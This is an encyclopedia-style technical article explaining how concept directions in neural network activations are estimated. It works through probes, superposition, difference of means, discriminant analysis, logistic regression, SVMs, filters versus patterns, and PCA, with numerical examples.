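# Concept directions in neural networks and how a single semantic feature is isolated

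## What is a concept direction?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers along which the network's state varies with a property that a person can name, such as the gender of a noun, the sentiment of a film review or the presence of stripes in a photograph. Researchers look for such directions because a network turns a sentence into thousands of unlabeled numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. If a property lies along one direction, researchers can recover it with a weighted sum of those numbers, and engineers can try to strengthen or remove it by shifting the network's state along that direction. How well this picture holds depends largely on how one interprets it.

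### Activations, scores and subspaces

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and its output for a given input to the network is called that input's activation at that layer. The activation has a fixed length d, often above a thousand in current language models, so one can treat it as a point in a space with d axes.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, keeping the number of entries the same. The running sum is called the residual stream. In lecture slides from Stanford, Işık (2026) gives a toy example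 in which one layer checks a vector for the features "Michael" and "Jordan" and, when both are present, adds the features for "plays basketball", which later layers can then use.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. An activation's score on a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. For example, with d = 3, the activation a = (5, 0, 2) has a score of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3 on the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of a that lies along u, its projection, is 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4, 2). The remainder's score on u is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so no part of it lies along u. The activation (1, 3, 7) also has a score of 3, so the score alone can't distinguish it from a. A perfect gender direction should give the same score to different activations that match in gender, because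 the score should ignore everything else.

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions, so one direction spans a line and two span a plane. If b₁, …, bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of a onto it is (a·b₁)b₁ + … + (a·bₖ)bₖ, which is the sum of the projections of a onto each vector.

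A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinates. The network's d separate numbers already provide one, but there is often no reason to expect each number to stand for one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble the axes of the residual stream with an invertible linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. The individual axes of the residual stream therefore have no special status. Axes do have a special status in layers that apply a non-linear function to each number separately, where they are called neurons. Even there, a neuron can respond to two concepts without the concepts being mixed up. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two concepts start on two perpendicular axes and both directions are then rotated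 by 45°. Every neuron now responds to both concepts, but their directions are still perpendicular and rotating back recovers everything. Because concept directions need not line up with the axes, one has to search for them.

### From word arithmetic to activations

The search for concept directions began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that pairs of words with the same relation tend to differ by about the same vector, called an offset. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". Using these offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical analogies.

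The king and queen analogy was a favourable example. GloVe, a later set of embeddings, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, tested the method on a broader range of relations, in a benchmark known as BATS, and GloVe's accuracy fell below 30%. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude from this gap that whether anyone observes linear structure depends on the embedding, the test set and the relation.

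Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, turned the offset into a direction against which other words could be measured. They used 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Google News and ten word pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. The ten differences were not parallel, because each pair has its own associations, some words have second meanings ("grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation), and counts from a finite text are noisy. But a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences, and they took it as the gender direction g. Any word vector w then splits, as in the example above, into (w·g)g and a remainder.

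Scoring occupations on the simpler she–he difference put homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protégé at the "he" end. The scores correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. This was evidence of the bias under study, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to isolate gender, because a direction built from words that differ in gender by definition also ranks words that do not.

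A running network has no fixed table of words to subtract, so researchers turned to classifiers. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers, known as linear probes, on the activations of vision models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) summarises the result: probes extracted features like the presence of a cat or a dog better from deeper layers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a linear probe to define a direction. To get a direction for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at some layer, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues call this vector a concept activation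 vector. They then tested whether a small step along it raises the network's score for "zebra".

They also noticed that the procedure returns a vector even when random images replace the striped ones. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random counterexamples each time, and kept a concept only if its effect on the class was consistent across runs.

### More concepts than dimensions

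Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its current form. If concepts correspond to directions, an activation is a weighted sum, a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of concept i and xᵢ measures how strongly the input has it. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore store more concepts than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

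Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. This arrangement causes cross-talk. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so an input that contains only one feature at strength 1 also scores 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a later non-linear step can remove small false readings. These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. The result still motivated later work, such as sparse autoencoders, which try to recover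 the overlapping directions of a trained model.

Superposition also makes a poor score from a linear probe weak evidence that a concept is missing. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the stored number is the first minus the second. However rare the features are, no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either. A nonlinear readout that assigns positive values to one feature and negative values to the other is wrong only when both are present. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, this readout explains about 95% of the variance.

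Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a linear map can read the features back). If at most k of m features are present at a time, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for non-linear decoding. Linear decoding needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square of k, but the number of features that fit is still exponential in the number of neurons.

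### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found the phrase in three papers before 2022, including a 1976 study of how people picture numbers along a line, and in 612 papers by December 2025. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

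The strong form has since met counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form claims only that some features are linear, so no counterexample can refute it. One solid example makes the weak form true, but the weak form doesn't predict whether the next concept will be linear. Lee and colleagues add that the evidence does not accumulate in the usual way. For example, two papers may both report a gender direction where one means the step from "king" to "queen" and the other means bias in sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones used in earlier experiments.

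The phrase "represented as a direction" is also ambiguous. According to Braun, it can mean merely that a concept correlates with the score in some contexts. It can also mean that the same direction works across contexts and languages, or that the score rises steadily with the strength of the concept. A direction may have the first property without the others.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question about linear representation with a local one. Anyone making a claim about linear representation should name the model M, the layer l (or other location), the concept f and the dataset D. OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, shows why even the wording of the concept matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached 62–75% accuracy, but relabeling the stones as the current player's or the opponent's raised accuracy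 to 99% with the same model and game.

For a claim about what can be read from the activations, their definition is this. Write a(x) for the activation of input x at layer l of model M, and y(x) for the correct label. The concept is linearly represented there, over D, if there exist a matrix W and a vector b such that

E[ ℓ( W a(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

Here ℓ is a measure of error, E is its average over the dataset, and ε is a tolerance fixed beforehand, so the claim can be tested and found false. If ℓ is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy, and ε = 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy. For a yes-or-no concept, W can be a single row of numbers, and that row, scaled to length 1, is a concept direction. The tolerance has to be well below the error of always guessing the more common label. For example, if 95% of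 the examples in D lack the concept, a probe with W = 0 that always answers "no" also meets the tolerance of 0.05.

### Readable and used

A concept can meet this definition without affecting what the model does. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that a claim also specify whether it concerns how a representation is formed (the step from input to activation) or how it is used (the step from activation to output). A probe tests only formation. To test use, researchers must intervene by replacing the activation with an altered version and checking that the output changes as it would if the concept itself had changed. Attempts to connect formation and use, notably through a redefined dot product called the causal inner product, rely on theory about the last layer, while much of the probing evidence comes from middle layers.

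Shi and colleagues grade claims more finely, in six levels. A claim may be that (1) some decoder can beat a guess that ignores the activation, (2) a decoder of a stated kind can read the concept accurately, (3) the direction itself has been identified, (4) a reconstruction of the activation can replace the original without changing the model's behaviour, (5) an intervention on the concept changes behaviour through the claimed mechanism, or (6) the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. They warn against treating these levels as successive steps. In particular, reading a concept accurately does not establish that one has found *the* direction, because several directions may allow accurate reading.

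### Three demands on an isolated concept

A direction isolates a concept if the concept can be read from the direction, cannot be read from the rest of the activation, and is the only thing the direction carries. A successful probe on the direction establishes only the first condition. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) provides measures for all three, which apply to subspaces of any size. Retention is the accuracy of a probe trained inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of a probe trained on what remains outside it. Testing the third condition requires a second concept. Purity is the error rate of a probe trained to read the second concept from the subspace, so it should be high. Interference is the error rate for the second concept after the subspace has been removed, and it should be low.

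A concept can be fully readable from a subspace even when much of the information about it lies outside that subspace. Naowarat and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to convert short biographies into vectors, one per biography. Each biography was labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They then estimated a gender subspace in two ways, with an ordinary linear classifier and with LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. A probe could predict gender from either subspace as well as from the full vector. Hardly any readable gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a great deal remained outside the classifier's. The vectors encode gender redundantly, so someone who had tested only how well each subspace predicts gender would have taken either one for the place where BERT encodes it.

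Both gender subspaces did well on the third demand, since they contained little information about profession, but this is less impressive because a single dimension has little room to distinguish 28 professions. The two estimated profession subspaces, which have many dimensions, did worse and contained some information about gender. Anyone who claims that one concept is separate from another therefore has to specify which of the two subspaces was probed.

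## How is a direction found from labelled examples?

The two gender subspaces that Naowarat and colleagues compared came from the same data and differed only in the estimation method. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers mostly use one of four: difference of means, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine. All four take the same input, which is a set of activations a₁, …, aₙ from one layer, each with a label yᵢ that is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Each returns a vector w, which one then scales to length 1. (Researchers can also train a direction through the model's output, but these four need only activations and labels.)

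### Four estimators

Difference of means is the simplest. If μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, the direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

The difference between the mean positive and mean negative activations points in the direction that gives the largest gap between the two groups' average scores. The method has no settings to tune, and random labelling errors are expected to shorten the difference but not change its direction. For example, if a tenth of the "positive" examples are really negatives picked at random, the expected result is 0.9(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means under correct labels. However, the method ignores how widely scores spread around each mean, and the result includes any other property that happens to be more common among the positive examples.

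Linear discriminant analysis, also known as Fisher's discriminant, corrects for the spread. The covariance matrix Σ lists how much each coordinate varies within a class (on its diagonal) and how each pair of coordinates varies together (off the diagonal). If both classes have the same Σ, the direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ. The resulting direction maximises the squared gap between the mean scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better. Σ is hard to estimate because it has 500,500 distinct entries when the activations have 1,000 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common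 fix is to add a constant to every diagonal entry, and the larger the constant, the closer the direction is to the difference of means.

Logistic regression fits a probability. It sets P(y = +1 | a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·a + b))) and chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C × the sum over i of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))).

The sum is large when the model gives the correct labels a low probability, the first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between them. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the classes, but for Gaussian classes with a shared Σ and plenty of data, it finds the same direction as discriminant analysis. When there are more dimensions than examples, it is common for some boundary to separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling the w that defines such a boundary always improves the fit, so there is no best solution without the first term. The direction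 then depends on C or on when training stops.

The linear support vector machine (SVM) keeps the first term and replaces each logarithm with max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b)), which is zero for any example far enough on the correct side. For separable classes and a large C, the solution is the boundary with the widest empty strip around it, of width 2/‖w‖. Examples well outside the strip have no influence, so the direction can depend on a few borderline cases, and a few wrong labels can rotate it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a vision model for skin lesions by mislabelling more and more examples. The directions from linear classifiers deteriorated quickly, while the difference of means stayed accurate.

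Setting the derivatives to zero shows that logistic regression and the SVM each return a difference of *weighted* means, where harder examples weigh more. In logistic regression, an example's weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. In the SVM, the weight is zero for every correctly classified example outside the margin. The result is close to the ordinary difference of means if all examples are about equally hard, but depends mostly on the borderline examples if the classes overlap.

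### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the two classes are equally likely and Gaussian, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and shared covariance Σ = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 9]]. The first coordinate carries the concept. The second is a nuisance variable, such as sentence length, with the same mean in both classes. Within each class, its standard deviation is 3, compared with 1 for the first coordinate, and the correlation between the two is 0.5.

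To grade a direction w, take the gap between the two mean scores and divide it by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

d′ = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / √(wᵀΣw).

If we subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one, the difference has a mean equal to the gap between the class means and a variance twice that within each class. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

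The difference of means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which has the direction (1, 0). Its d′ is 2/√1 = 2, so its AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

Discriminant analysis multiplies the difference in means, (2, 0), by the inverse of Σ. The determinant of Σ is 1 × 9 − 1.5² = 6.75, so the inverse is [[9, −1.5], [−1.5, 1]] / 6.75. The product is (18, −3)/6.75, which is proportional to (6, −1). Along (6, −1), the gap between the means is 6 × 2 = 12 and the variance is 36 − 18 + 9 = 27, so d′ = 12/√27 = 2.31 and the AUROC is Φ(2.31/√2) = Φ(1.63) = 0.95.

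The better classifier puts a negative weight on sentence length because length, which does not predict the class on its own, is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. Within a class, a length of x₂ predicts an error of (1.5/9)x₂ = x₂/6 in the first coordinate. Subtracting that prediction gives x₁ − x₂/6, which is the score on (6, −1) up to scale. For example, a negative sentence with activation (0.5, 6) scores 0.5 on (1, 0), which puts it on the wrong side of zero. Its length of 6 predicts an error of 1, so the corrected score is −0.5, which is on the right side.

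Logistic regression and the SVM tilt for the same reason. Pahde and colleagues proved that if two weight vectors give the same mean scores, the one whose scores vary less has the higher expected likelihood in logistic regression. They proved a similar result for the SVM's margin when the sample is large.

### Filters and patterns

Two directions in the example could reasonably be called the concept's direction. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who worked on brain imaging, distinguished them as the filter and the pattern. A *filter* is the set of weights that reads a signal best, here (6, −1). A *pattern* is the direction in which the measurements move when the signal changes, here (1, 0). Someone who read the filter as a description of the concept would wrongly conclude that sentences with the concept tend to be shorter.

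Brain researchers face this problem when they reconstruct a sound from electrical recordings of the scalp. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* explains that some of the fitted weights may only cancel irrelevant correlations in the data. Haufe's remedy, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to brain scans, is to multiply the filter by the covariance of the inputs. In the example, the covariance of all activations together is [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 9]], because the distance between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate. Multiplying it by (6, −1) gives (12 − 1.5, 9 − 9) = (10.5, 0), which is again the pattern.

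Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the two directions the decoding direction and the encoding direction. They use the first to identify what an activation contains and the second to help measure how the concept influences the network's predictions. They criticize many papers for using the decoding direction for both.

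Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the second job needs the pattern. Suppose a later part of the network, the readout, computes a weighted sum r·a, and an engineer wants the result not to depend on the concept. A readout perpendicular to the pattern, such as r = (0, 1) in the worked example, has the same average output for both classes. Making r perpendicular to the filter isn't enough, because r = (1, 6) is perpendicular to the filter (6, −1) but its output still differs by 2 between the class means. Erasure raises a similar issue, and the erasure method LEACE reads the concept with the filter and subtracts along the pattern.

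Filters also depend on the units of measurement. Pahde and colleagues proved that multiplying a coordinate by some factor multiplies the pattern's entry for that coordinate by the same factor, but divides the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by it. If the first coordinate in the example becomes ten times larger, the filter changes from (6, −1) to (0.6, −1). Its AUROC is still 0.95, but its angle to the concept axis grows from 9° to 59°.

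### Tests on vision models

To find out how much this matters in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, increased the brightness of hand X-rays, and swapped the distinguishing parts of computer-generated birds. Each edit produced a pair of images, one with the concept and one without, and they took the difference between the two images' activations as the true direction for that pair. The difference of means had a higher cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors) with the true directions than the SVM's weights did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM's weights separated the two classes better, as the theory predicts.

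The alignment test somewhat favours the difference of means, since the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. Their tests of what one can do with the direction depend less on that definition. In one, they trained VGG16 on data in which timestamps appeared only on melanomas, so the model learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on using the timestamp direction and tested it on images that all had timestamps. Accuracy was 28% without the penalty, 36% with the SVM's direction, 37% with logistic regression's and 69% with the difference of means. On clean images, the difference of means lowered accuracy from 82% to 80%.

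The advantage was smaller in a vision transformer, where the same test gave 73% for the difference of means and 72% for logistic regression, and logistic regression was a point ahead on the X-rays. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and moved gradually from the filter to the pattern. They used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine cut-out birds with photographed backgrounds. In their training set every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could label every image correctly using only the background. They trained a readout on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model they kept fixed, and penalised the readout for relying on an estimated background direction. They then tested it on birds shown over both backgrounds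 and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. This accuracy is high only if the penalty stops the readout from relying on the background, which requires a good estimate of the background direction.

With the difference of means, worst-group accuracy was about 90%. With the weights of a logistic regression fitted to the same balanced images, it was about 80%. To fill in the space between filter and pattern, they used a family of directions from statistics called continuum regression. Each member is the unit vector v that maximises

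R²(v) × V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between score and label, V is the variance of the scores over all the data, and γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is Fisher's discriminant. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows without limit it becomes the first direction of principal component analysis, which ignores the labels.

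In the worked example, the filter has a higher R² than the pattern (0.57 against 0.50), but its scores have a lower variance (1.70 against 2.00). The pattern ranks higher at γ = 1 because its product of R² and variance is 1.00, against 0.97 for the filter.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was lowest at the Fisher end, at about 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. The nonlinear readout did best near γ = 1.5, where it scored about 1.5 points above the difference of means. Fel and colleagues explain that the Fisher end did poorly because the penalty fell on coordinates that hardly vary, so the readout could still use the ones through which the background has most of its effect.

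Estimation error may also have contributed. They fitted these directions on a validation set of 512 images, and a covariance matrix for DINOv2's 384 coordinates has 73,920 distinct entries to estimate. This would also help explain why Fisher's discriminant did so much worse than logistic regression, although the two aim at the same direction for Gaussian classes. Either way, the exact mix of prediction and variance hardly matters within the broad plateau, which is good news for anyone who uses the difference of means.

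### When the label brings something else along

So far, the nuisance had the same average in both classes. Suppose the means in the worked example are instead (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with Σ unchanged, so that sentences with the concept also tend to be longer. The difference of means is then (2, 2), which is 45° from the concept axis and weights the concept and length equally. Its d′ is 4/√13 = 1.11, and its AUROC falls to 0.78. It is still a correct pattern for the label, but the label now stands for a mixture of the concept and length.

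Discriminant analysis gives a better direction here, but only because length happens to vary so much within each class that it predicts the label poorly and gets little weight. The direction is proportional to (15, −1), which is 4° from the concept axis and has an AUROC of 0.93. If length had a variance of 0.25 and no correlation with the first coordinate, discriminant analysis would return (1, 4), which is mostly length. No formula can fix this, because nothing in the activations or the labels marks one coordinate as the concept and the other as the nuisance.

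The Waterbirds training set is the extreme case because every waterbird is over water, so the difference between the mean activations for water and land is the same vector as the difference for waterbirds and landbirds. Fel and colleagues therefore estimated the background direction from separate data. They took 64 birds, showed each one over both backgrounds, subtracted each bird's land activation from its water activation, and averaged the 64 differences. This subtraction cancels whatever the bird contributes equally to both activations.

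The two inputs in a matched pair differ only in the concept. The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the averages, so the estimator is still the difference of means, and only the data has changed. In the worked example, if both members of each pair have the same length, the second coordinate cancels and the result points along (1, 0) again.

Matching also reduces sampling error. With 50 unmatched examples per class, the standard error of the difference in the length coordinate is 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6. If the classes differ by 2 in the first coordinate, an error of that size tilts the estimated direction by 17°, even when length and label are unrelated. Perfectly matched pairs eliminate this error.

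Matched pairs are not always available. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues needed a direction for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, but nobody can X-ray the same patient in the same state with and without a drain. They balanced the groups instead, using 150 X-rays for each combination of drain or no drain and collapsed lung or not, so that collapsed lungs were equally common on both sides of the subtraction. Unlike a good matched pair, balancing controls only for irrelevant differences that someone has thought to label.

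How well a pair isolates a feature depends on how little else the edit changes. Adding a timestamp to a photograph leaves the rest nearly unchanged, but edits to language are harder to confine to one feature. The differences within Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs, for example, were not parallel to one another. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to match their pairs closely by using prompts about a failure the model had supposedly committed, identical except for a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. However, they averaged the activations over the model's own replies, which were not matched in this way, and an honest reply and an evasive one can also differ in length, tone and vocabulary.

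### How far the estimators agree in practice

Herbster and colleagues also compared two of the estimators, logistic regression and the difference of means, in the language models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used 50 such scenarios for honesty and 50 emotionally difficult messages for compassion, each message with a compassionate and a dismissive reply. They computed the cosine similarity between the two estimators' directions at every layer, then averaged over layers.

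| Concept | Model | Mean cosine similarity | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 37° |

Even a cosine similarity of 0.80 is far above chance, since two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower agreement for honesty in Qwen to overlap between the classes, which makes the boundary rotate to classify more examples correctly. Their explanation is consistent with the weighted-means account, in which overlap shifts the weight to borderline examples.

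They suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice in such cases. That is reasonable for deciding whether a given token needs correction, which is one of their uses for it. But the vision experiments suggest that the difference of means is better for choosing the direction in which to push the activation. The cosine similarities alone can't show which method is better, because they measure how close the two estimates are to each other, not how close either is to the concept.

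High agreement between estimators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The filter and the pattern in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but changing the units lowers it to 0.51. Estimators can also agree and both be wrong. If the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the two coordinates have equal variances and no correlation, discriminant analysis and the difference of means both return (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1 even though both are 45° away from the concept.

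## When does principal component analysis find the concept?

Unlike the four estimators so far, principal component analysis (PCA) does not need labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first component is the concept's direction only if the concept accounts for more of the variation in the activations than anything else does.

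### What the first component maximises

PCA starts by centring the activations, which means subtracting their mean μ from each one. It then forms the total covariance matrix

T = the average over i of (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The variance of the scores on a unit vector v is vᵀTv, which is largest when v is the leading eigenvector of T. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor (its eigenvalue) equals the variance along it.

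Principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign of v, because the data have the same variance along v and −v. EasySteer, a software framework for steering (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), compares the average scores of the positive and negative examples and flips v if the positives score lower. This step uses labels only to choose between v and −v.

To see where the concept enters, split each centred activation into its deviation from its own class mean and the deviation of that class mean from μ. The products of the two parts average to zero, because deviations from a class mean cancel within the class. What remains is

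T = Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, with Δ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where p is the share of positive examples and Σ is the within-class covariance (the weighted average, if the classes differ). The variance along v is therefore vᵀΣv + p(1 − p)(v·Δ)², and only the second term depends on the difference between the classes. Spread within the classes counts against a direction in discriminant analysis, but PCA adds the two terms, so there it counts in the direction's favour.

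In the worked example from the last section, the class means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the total covariance was [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 9]]. The difference between the class means contributes 1 of the 2 units of variance along the concept axis. The largest eigenvalue is 9.31, with eigenvector (0.20, 0.98), so the first component points mostly along the length axis, 78° from the concept axis. Along this component, the class means are 0.40 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 3.04. That gives d′ = 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.54, compared with an AUROC of 0.92 for the difference of means.

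The correlation between the two coordinates helps PCA a little in this example. Without it, the total covariance matrix is diagonal, with a variance of 2 for the concept axis and the nuisance variance for the length axis. The first component is the axis with the larger variance, so it is the concept axis only if the nuisance variance is below 2. Here the nuisance variance is 9, so the first component is length and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

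That threshold of 2 also assumes that half the examples are positive. If only 5% are, the class term shrinks from 1 to 0.05 × 0.95 × 2² = 0.19, and the nuisance variance has to be below 1.19. PCA's result also depends on how each coordinate is scaled. Making the first coordinate of the original example ten times larger raises PCA's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92, although the activations contain the same information.

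In the example, PCA still captures the concept in its second component, (0.98, −0.20), which is very close to the discriminant direction (6, −1) and has an AUROC of 0.95. However, this component accounts for only 15% of the variance, and the unlabelled data give no reason to single it out. One could inspect both components here, but choosing among thousands requires labels.

A large first eigenvalue doesn't help with that choice. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) measures how concentrated a layer's activations are by the first component's share of the total variance. The paper cautions that when this share is high but the classes are poorly separated, the activations vary mainly along a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. The worked example is such a case, with a share of 85%.

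The sentence-length example was invented, but word length caused a similar problem in a real study. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first released in 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for word relations in early activations of the language model Gemma-2-2b. If "capital of" were a direction, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" would be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". The steps weren't parallel, and the first principal component mainly represented word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the comparison. Discriminant analysis, fitted to separate the different relations, removed such distortions and made the steps much closer to parallel.

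### Different procedures under one name

Researchers apply PCA to several kinds of input, and the choice of input determines whether the matrix contains the class difference. The table applies when the classes are equally common and sampling error is ignored. C is the covariance of the differences within matched pairs.

| PCA applied to | Matrix whose leading eigenvector it finds |
|---|---|
| Positive examples only | Σ |
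| All activations | Σ + ¼ΔΔᵀ |
| Differences of random pairs | 2Σ + ½ΔΔᵀ |
| Differences of matched pairs, centred | C |
| Differences of matched pairs, uncentred or with random signs | C + ΔΔᵀ |

**Positive examples only.** If we run PCA only on examples that contain the concept, centring subtracts their mean, μ₊. This removes what the concept contributes to all of them and leaves only the variation among them. In the worked example, PCA then returns the direction (0.18, 0.98), which has an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. PCA can still find the concept if it comes in degrees and varies more than length, topic and everything else. Positive film reviews, for example, vary along a sentiment direction because they range from mild to ecstatic.

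**Random pairs.** Linear artificial tomography, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as part of an approach called representation engineering, applies PCA to differences between activations. If the pairs are random, half of them contain one positive and one negative example, and the average of ddᵀ over their differences d is 2Σ + ΔΔᵀ. The other half contain two examples with the same label, and their average is 2Σ. The overall average is 2Σ + ½ΔΔᵀ, which is twice the total covariance, so PCA on these differences finds the same direction as PCA on all the activations. Some implementations first scale every difference to length 1. This breaks the exact equality and limits the influence of extreme activations, but it adds no information about which pairs differ in the concept.

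Labels help somewhat even when the pairs are not matched. If each pair consists of a positive and a random negative, and the differences are not centred, the matrix is 2Σ + ΔΔᵀ. In the uncorrelated version of the example, PCA then picks the concept axis whenever the nuisance variance is below 3, instead of 2.

The differences dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ within matched pairs have mean Δ, so centring them subtracts the concept itself. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give the extreme case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but centring makes every difference zero. With no variance, the first principal component is undefined.

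Skipping the centring fixes this. Henry (2026) points out in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that uncentred PCA uses C + ΔΔᵀ, where C is the covariance of the paired differences and Δ is their mean. Its leading eigenvector therefore approaches the direction of the difference of means when Δ is large compared with the variation between pairs. Randomly flipping the sign of each difference d has the same effect, because the mean becomes zero, so centring removes nothing, while ddᵀ stays the same.

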